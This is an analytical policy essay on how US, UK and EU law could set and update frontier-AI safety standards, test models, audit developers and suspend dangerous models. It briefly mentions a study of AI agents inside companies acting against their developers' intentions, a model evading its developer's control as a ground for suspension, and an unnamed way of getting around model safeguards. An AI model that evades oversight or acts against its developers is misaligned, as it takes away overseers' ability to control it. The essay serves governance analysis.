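METR's sample threshold for cyberattacks comes with two safeguards. Before developing a model that reaches the threshold, the company must protect the model's weights against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of anyone who gets access to its advanced cyber abilities. The table shows how lawmakers could write the second safeguard in each of three designs.

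| Design | What the law would require | Who updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules in law | If a model solves eight-hour cyber challenges at least half the time, the developer must verify the identity of every user with access to those abilities. | The legislature |
| Broad principle with technical guidance | The developer must reduce the risk of catastrophic cyberattacks to an acceptable level. An agency publishes the eight-hour test and the identity check as one accepted way to do this. | The agency updates the guidance |
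| Company policy with a legal minimum | The developer must publish and follow its own cyber threshold and safeguards. These must be at least as protective as the eight-hour test and the identity check. | The company, above the minimum; the legislature or an agency changes the minimum |

**Detailed rules** are the easiest to enforce because an official needs only the test result and the list of users. Companies can lobby hard while legislators write the law, as the cut in SB 53's maximum fine suggests, but they can't quietly change the threshold afterwards. The rule fails when it becomes outdated. Models might learn to cause serious damage through many short tasks, none of which would take an expert eight hours. Or defences might improve until an eight-hour attack was no longer dangerous, and the law would still burden legitimate security researchers.

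**A broad principle** covers both cases, because the duty concerns the risk rather than a particular test. The agency can publish a better test within months. But the agency may depend on developers for much of its expertise, and a government that favours the industry can influence it without changing the law. According to the Associated Press, White House officials recently asked CAISI's leaders to report to them informally. This could bring the centre more money and attention, but critics worry that it could also politicise its decisions.

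The principle also depends on the agency finishing its guidance. If it doesn't, companies and officials will argue about what "acceptable" means, and a prosecutor may avoid a case based on such a vague word. NIST's misuse guidelines show that this is a real danger. The legislature could reduce that danger by writing a default test into the law that applies until the agency publishes its own.

Company-written policies can change fastest, though a government minimum limits how far companies can loosen them. A developer that found an eight-hour threshold too lenient could adopt a four-hour threshold the same week. It could not move to twelve hours, however good its reasons, until officials changed the minimum. SB 53 follows this design but sets almost no minimum. It grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first proposed the "trust but verify" approach. Because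 the law lets companies write the most important part of the standards, they don't need to capture a regulator to control it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a stronger version, in which developers would publish frameworks that met federal standards and government-accredited private verifiers would check them. A verifier that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, so the government would also assign some audits itself. The verifiers would share what they learned with the people preparing the next standards. This would help with the problem of small corrections, since verifiers would often be the first outsiders to notice that a test no longer worked.

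The third design seems best for thresholds and tests, as long as an agency can raise the minimum without new legislation. Detailed law suits duties that don't depend on the state of the science, such as reporting deadlines and access for auditors. Three bills now before Congress or in draft would create a federal regulator that could raise the minimum. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, whose work covers standards, has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

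### Updating California's definitions and the EU Code

Laws also need updating, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, says efficiency doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations when the law took effect in January 2026 would need about 2.1 × 10²⁵ by January 2029, roughly a fifth as many. If efficiency instead tripled every year, as in Anthropic's example of ordinary progress, the model would need only 3.7 × 10²⁴.

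The law would still cover the leading developers, because they also use more computing power each year. But it would miss companies a few years behind them, whose models could be as dangerous as those that worried legislators in 2025.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider international standards, comments from industry and academics, and whether outsiders could check which companies the law covers. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, so far as this serves the law's purposes. But the department can only advise. Legislators would have to pass a bill to change the definitions, and the Reason Foundation doubts that the department will be able to persuade them every time.

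The yearly review also leaves out the definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The department therefore doesn't have to consider whether more near misses should count as incidents, although a year of reports might provide good evidence on that question. Legislators could add both definitions to the review with a one-sentence amendment.

The EU can act with less legislation. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend to six. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage reviews of the Code "as appropriate", particularly as new standards emerge, but sets no interval. A fixed interval would be better. Companies that have signed the Code must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, and the AI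 Office could review the Code on the same schedule, using what it learns from their reports.

### Whether early standards freeze poor practice

A standard can be set too early. Anthropic originally set a three-month testing interval, then doubled it to get more thorough tests. If a standards body had copied the original interval and planned its next review for 2028, every developer might still be rushing its tests, and auditors would have spent years confirming that companies met a deadline that made the tests worse.

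Singer, Ziosi and colleagues share this concern, but the danger depends on what the standard requires. A standard could require every developer to report how many challenges it used, how many the model solved and what help the human experts had. This would do little harm even if the underlying test was poor, and it would help people discover the test's flaws.

The objection is strongest against numerical limits on capability or risk, where even the best company policies are weak. An agency can still set such limits if it publishes them as dated guidance, allows any alternative that gives at least as much protection, and must renew or replace them each year and explain why. Each limit should stay in force until the agency renews or replaces it. If it expired automatically, a company could escape it by waiting for an underfunded agency to miss its deadline.

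Delaying standards until the science improves does not stop current practice from becoming entrenched. SB 53 already requires frameworks built around capability thresholds, an approach that companies chose in 2023. A standard could also be written before the dispute over baselines is settled. It could require companies to publish results measured against both a fixed-year baseline and rivals' current models, so that officials could see how much a model's apparent safety depends on its competitors being dangerous.

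## What safety institutes, auditors and regulators each do

A standard can specify how many challenges belong in a test, but someone still has to run the test and act on a bad result. The work divides into five jobs:

1. studying what makes models dangerous and how to measure it;
2. testing a particular model and its safeguards;
3. checking that a developer follows its own safety policy;
4. judging whether that policy is good enough;
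5. ordering a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model.

For Anthropic's biological weapons threshold, a researcher develops a way to measure how much a model helps novices, and a tester uses it on the next Claude model. An auditor checks that Anthropic kept its classifiers running and published its risk report on time. Someone else has to decide whether classifiers are enough protection for a model that capable, which requires knowledge of biology and a view on how much risk the public should bear. An official who stops a release needs legal authority and evidence that a court would accept.

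The table shows who does each job under public authority. "Nobody" means no law on frontier AI gives anyone the job, though private groups may do some of it by invitation.

| Job | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | CAISI and the rest of NIST | AI Security Institute | AI Office, with a panel of independent scientists |
| Testing models | CAISI, largely by agreement | AI Security Institute, by agreement | AI Office, which can demand access |
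| Checking that a developer follows its policy | California's Attorney General, by suing; auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Nobody | AI Office |
| Judging whether the policy is adequate | Nobody | Nobody | AI Office, against the AI Act |
| Ordering a stop | Commerce Department, through export controls | Nobody | European Commission, for models on the EU market |

The largest gap in the United States is in the fourth job. California's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking a strict policy, but not for writing a weak one that covers the subjects the law lists. In Britain, a developer could ignore its own policy without breaking any law on frontier AI.

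### CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute

Neither institute has a founding statute. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI to mark a shift from safety towards growth, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). CAISI is a weak foundation for long-term oversight because a cabinet secretary can redirect it without a vote in Congress. The Senate bill would authorise CAISI in law, but only to develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and guidelines with industry.

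In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft House bill that would give CAISI a much larger role. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the bill would write CAISI into law and give it $300 million over three years. That is $100 million a year, ten times CAISI's current funding and somewhat more than the UK institute's budget of roughly $80 million.

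The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more money than CAISI but no more power to make developers cooperate, and both institutes rely on agreements. In August 2024, for example, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

Under such an agreement, the testers privately tell the developer what they got the model to do in the time they had, and the public may get a summary later. When the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they published their findings four weeks after Anthropic released the model. Anthropic could have used the results before the release, but nobody outside could check whether it had.

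### Access by consent and access by right

The Tony Blair Institute argues for keeping testers separate from regulators, partly because a company's engineers will speak more freely to people who can't punish them. METR's work with Anthropic offers some support for this. METR has no legal powers, but Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers for a study of the company's pace of development, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced. SB 53 does not give California the right to demand such scores or interviews.

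Competitors can also agree to take part in the same study. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined METR's pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, which examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR was able to state that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

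METR could not say the same about its later study of Anthropic, because the company removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Because of the companies' choices, outsiders could rely on METR's earlier report but largely had to take the later one on trust. Voluntary access is also least dependable when a test matters most, because a developer can refuse the next study and has most reason to do so when it expects bad results.

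Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent, either when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access through the model's API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but those measures concern the EU market and would be harder to use against a model that a company in San Francisco runs only for its own staff.

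The argument for consent is a good reason to keep testers from issuing orders, but not to let developers refuse testing. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence after a crash, but it can't ground an airline. That is the Federal Aviation Administration's job. An AI institute could likewise have a legal right to test models while a regulator decides what to do about the results. Engineers would still be guarded if they thought every remark would reach the regulator, so the law should state which findings the institute has to pass on.

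### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outside assessment by METR, which is not a government institute, changed a developer's work in the spring of 2026. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. It then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and promised another update if the final wording materially affected its opinion.

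The review improved Anthropic's reasoning but came too late to affect the launch, since Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February. An outside review can inform a release decision only if the company waits for it. Anthropic's policy does not generally require it to wait, though an unfavourable review may make the company more careful with the next model.

In its review of the August report, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, although it criticized the public version. METR was doing the fourth job, judging adequacy, for a single danger. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the full 186-page report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so. Anthropic had given the Trust that power only in April, so one unused opportunity proves little, but the power would add no protection if the Trust never used it.

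### Evaluators inside the company

McCandlish distinguished METR's study from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has since taken on. A reviewer like METR gets documents, data and interviews for a fixed period. An embedded evaluator stays on, with access close to an employee's, and can see how people make decisions as well as how they describe them afterwards. Embedded evaluators are therefore suited to the third job, checking compliance. If staff switched off a monitoring system for a weekend to finish a training run, an embedded evaluator might notice, but a reviewer who had already finished their report probably wouldn't.

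The evaluators' access may not really resemble an employee's. thezvi welcomes the programme but writes that developers aren't delivering everything they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect and finds full access expensive and annoying. Some limits are reasonable, since an evaluator may not need the details of a new training method to find out whether anyone tested the resulting model. But if the company alone decides what is relevant, it can exclude evaluators from the projects that worry them.

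An easy remedy would be to publish the number of evaluators' requests that the company refused, with a reason for each as far as confidentiality allows. Readers could then see whether refusals were rare or routine without learning anything confidential.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. It uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A group that studies unreleased models also needs the developers' goodwill, so refusing fees removes only part of the conflict of interest.

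Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that Anthropic and its circle have such close financial and personal ties to AI safety groups that outside auditing would give the company control over its rivals. Such ties don't show that an evaluator's findings are wrong, and METR criticised Anthropic's risk reports twice in 2026. But an evaluator with legal authority over several competitors should have to disclose its donors, and should not assess a company whose investors fund the evaluator.

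Donations are unlikely to fund annual audits of every large developer, so most proposals let companies pay their auditors. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would allow this if the fee didn't depend on the audit's outcome. That rule prevents a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. If a contract is worth $3 million a year and a critical report raises the chance of losing it from 10% to 50%, the report costs the auditor an expected $1.2 million in next year's fees.

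Under California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, the Attorney General would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would gain a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. That defence would give developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers a reason to compete on leniency. Amodei has since argued, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that obeying AI legislation should not by itself shield a company from liability.

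Under AB 1405, auditors would enrol with the state, which would publish information about them and take complaints of misconduct. This would make it easier to exclude a bad auditor, but a register doesn't require any developer to commission an audit, so it would be more useful combined with a duty like the one in Illinois.

Neither approach changes who picks the auditor. The conflict of interest would be much smaller if developers paid into a common fund and a public agency assigned auditors for fixed terms, because an auditor would gain nothing by pleasing the company.

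### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has already used a law written for another purpose to restrict access to frontier models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled them for everyone that night. The order covered even foreign nationals inside the United States, and Anthropic presumably couldn't sort its customers by nationality overnight. The suspension lasted almost three weeks.

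The government didn't publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs an export licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to China. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the June order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

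According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a way of getting around the models' safeguards. The company called the problem narrow and common to other models, and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Officials may have had better evidence than they shared. But without a published test, outsiders couldn't judge whether the danger justified the order, and other developers couldn't tell which weaknesses would get their own models suspended.

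Export controls are also poorly suited to this danger. Taken literally, the order would have cut off a French hospital while leaving an American free to misuse the models. And because Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Department of War since February, some observers suspected that the government was singling it out. Publishing the reasons for the order would have helped settle that suspicion. The episode shows that officials can act within days of a release, but a power to stop models needs to be based on testing and a stated standard.

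### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Obernolte and Trahan put their safety proposals into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its introduction on 23 July and its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill gives the last three of the five jobs to three different parties, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

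- An independent auditor would check each year whether a large developer complied with its duties.
- A private "independent verification organisation", licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce, would continuously assess whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards were adequate. It could see unredacted material at any time.
- The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

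A verifier that finds such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. This is close to the aviation arrangement, because the people with access can't issue orders but are legally required to report a specific kind of finding.

The bill would also narrow the gap that SB 53 leaves for well-funded start-ups. A company with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations would count as large if, over the previous three years, its revenue exceeded $50 million and it spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would therefore need a framework and an audit. It would not need a verifier, because that duty starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

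In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, about 18% of daily revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year.

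Verifiers would apply a standard that sets no upper limit on catastrophic risk. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $100 billion, so it would pass if its developer could make a plausible case for $200 billion in benefits, even though the people who bore the risk might see little of the benefit. The Under Secretary could set firmer minimum requirements for frameworks, and would have 180 days to write them.

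The emergency power is also limited because it requires an "imminent" risk. An AI system that steadily speeds up AI research may not pose an imminent risk of catastrophe until it is too late for an order to prevent it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic called in June for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* framework asked for authority "with teeth" but warned against overly broad power. The draft its lobbyists showed to congressional offices was narrower.

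Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model but couldn't suspend it alone, and no other agency could act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft didn't make automated AI research a separate ground for suspension, although Anthropic had wanted mandatory tests for it in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

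Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that officials could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The criticism is fair, but the FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends on nearly the same thresholds. Both bills follow California's SB 53, which uses its thresholds to define the risks that developers must plan for and report on. The two federal proposals also use them to limit when the government can intervene, and a threshold that suits planning and reporting may be too high for an emergency order.

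The need for a judge is the more important difference. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers and rulemaking. He added that someone serious about safety might still want to limit those powers if they expected a president to use them against a company he disliked. The June order gives Anthropic an obvious reason to worry about that. Bullock also thought the draft gave auditors better access to information.

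The FRONTIER Act addresses the same worry with less delay. The Secretary could act first and would then have to defend a public, time-limited order, whereas under Anthropic's draft a dangerous model could stay in use during legal proceedings. If the Act had applied in June, the government would have had to identify an imminent catastrophe or let Anthropic's models run, unless it could still rely on export controls. The bill makes its procedure the only federal way to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but officials might argue that an export order rests on other grounds.

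Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company's draft bill didn't include everything it wanted. In comments reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that Anthropic would revise the bill's language on state law to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

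### Amodei's principles and OpenAI's proposal

Forty-five days after the leak became public, Amodei published five principles that went much further than the draft. They call for risk assessments before training or internal use, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model can help build its successor, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before advancing.

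| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers assess very large developers | Developers test; registered private evaluators assess them | Government agencies or bodies they license |
| Who may block a model | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Government, through a defined administrative process |
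| What they may block | Development, release and internal use | Release and use | Release, training and internal use |
| State law | No new state duties on frontier-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Overridden on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Survives; states may go further in most areas |

Bullock called Amodei's essay very good but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for what it proposed, because the only federal bill the company had promoted did so much less. Common Dreams published his comments along with an objection from Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, who thinks the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Congress could easily test Bullock's doubt by putting the principles into a bill and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

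The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) repeats the objection that such rules favour established companies. It also notes that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears that now look excessive. That episode is a better reason to demand evidence before each restriction than to oppose testing, which is how officials would get the evidence.

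OpenAI made its own case for national rules in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the company had specified the preemption of state law in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds or institutions needed to assess models. Policymakers would have to build much of that themselves. If Congress preempted state law first, state duties could disappear before there was anyone to test models or an agreed threshold for blocking them. It would be safer to displace each state rule only once its federal replacement was working.

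### The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. Congress would decide to stop, so no agency would first have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. States could still regulate the systems that remained legal, because such a ban doesn't need to override state laws.

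The case for a ban is strongest if tests don't work. Common Dreams describes an essay in which Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models one by one will fail because nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. They argue that developers would carry on as before, but with official approval. The long dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research supports their doubts about measurement.

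Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. The first argument counts against a unilateral pause but is much weaker against one that China joined and inspectors could verify. The third assumes that someone can tell whether a model is safe, which Westover and Sheffield dispute.

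A ban wouldn't avoid the measurement problem altogether. An inspector would still have to decide when a system surpassed human abilities, and a company could claim its model fell just short. The temporary pause might be easier to enforce if the law tied it to something countable, such as computing power, but that would also stop some harmless research.

### What would happen to state laws

Congress has displaced state laws on new technologies many times. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) identify three main purposes for doing so: preventing conflicting laws from breaking up a national industry, stopping one state from imposing its preferences on the others, and drawing on federal expertise, especially in national security. They also find that Congress doesn't usually remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones, and that differences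 between states are seldom enough on their own to justify preemption.

The argument that state laws conflict is fairly weak for frontier safety, because California and New York have passed nearly the same law. Federal expertise is a better argument. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons may require classified knowledge, and it makes little sense for each state to hire its own specialists. That is a reason to centralise testing, but it has little bearing on whether New York may ask for an incident report within 72 hours.

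The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new duties on all these subjects, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The draft it came from would also suspend for three years state laws on how developers build models, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because of its sweeping preemption.

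Trahan is reworking the bill to displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and to add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Under this version, New York could keep a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents even if the federal one were 15 days. If a state law required faster reports but covered fewer kinds of incident, a court might have to decide whether it was stricter.

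None of these proposals was law on 1 December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would still need four Republicans, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. Cimino wrote that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also constrain regulation. Trahan's new version includes less preemption than the July bill did, so she may have to offer those members something else.
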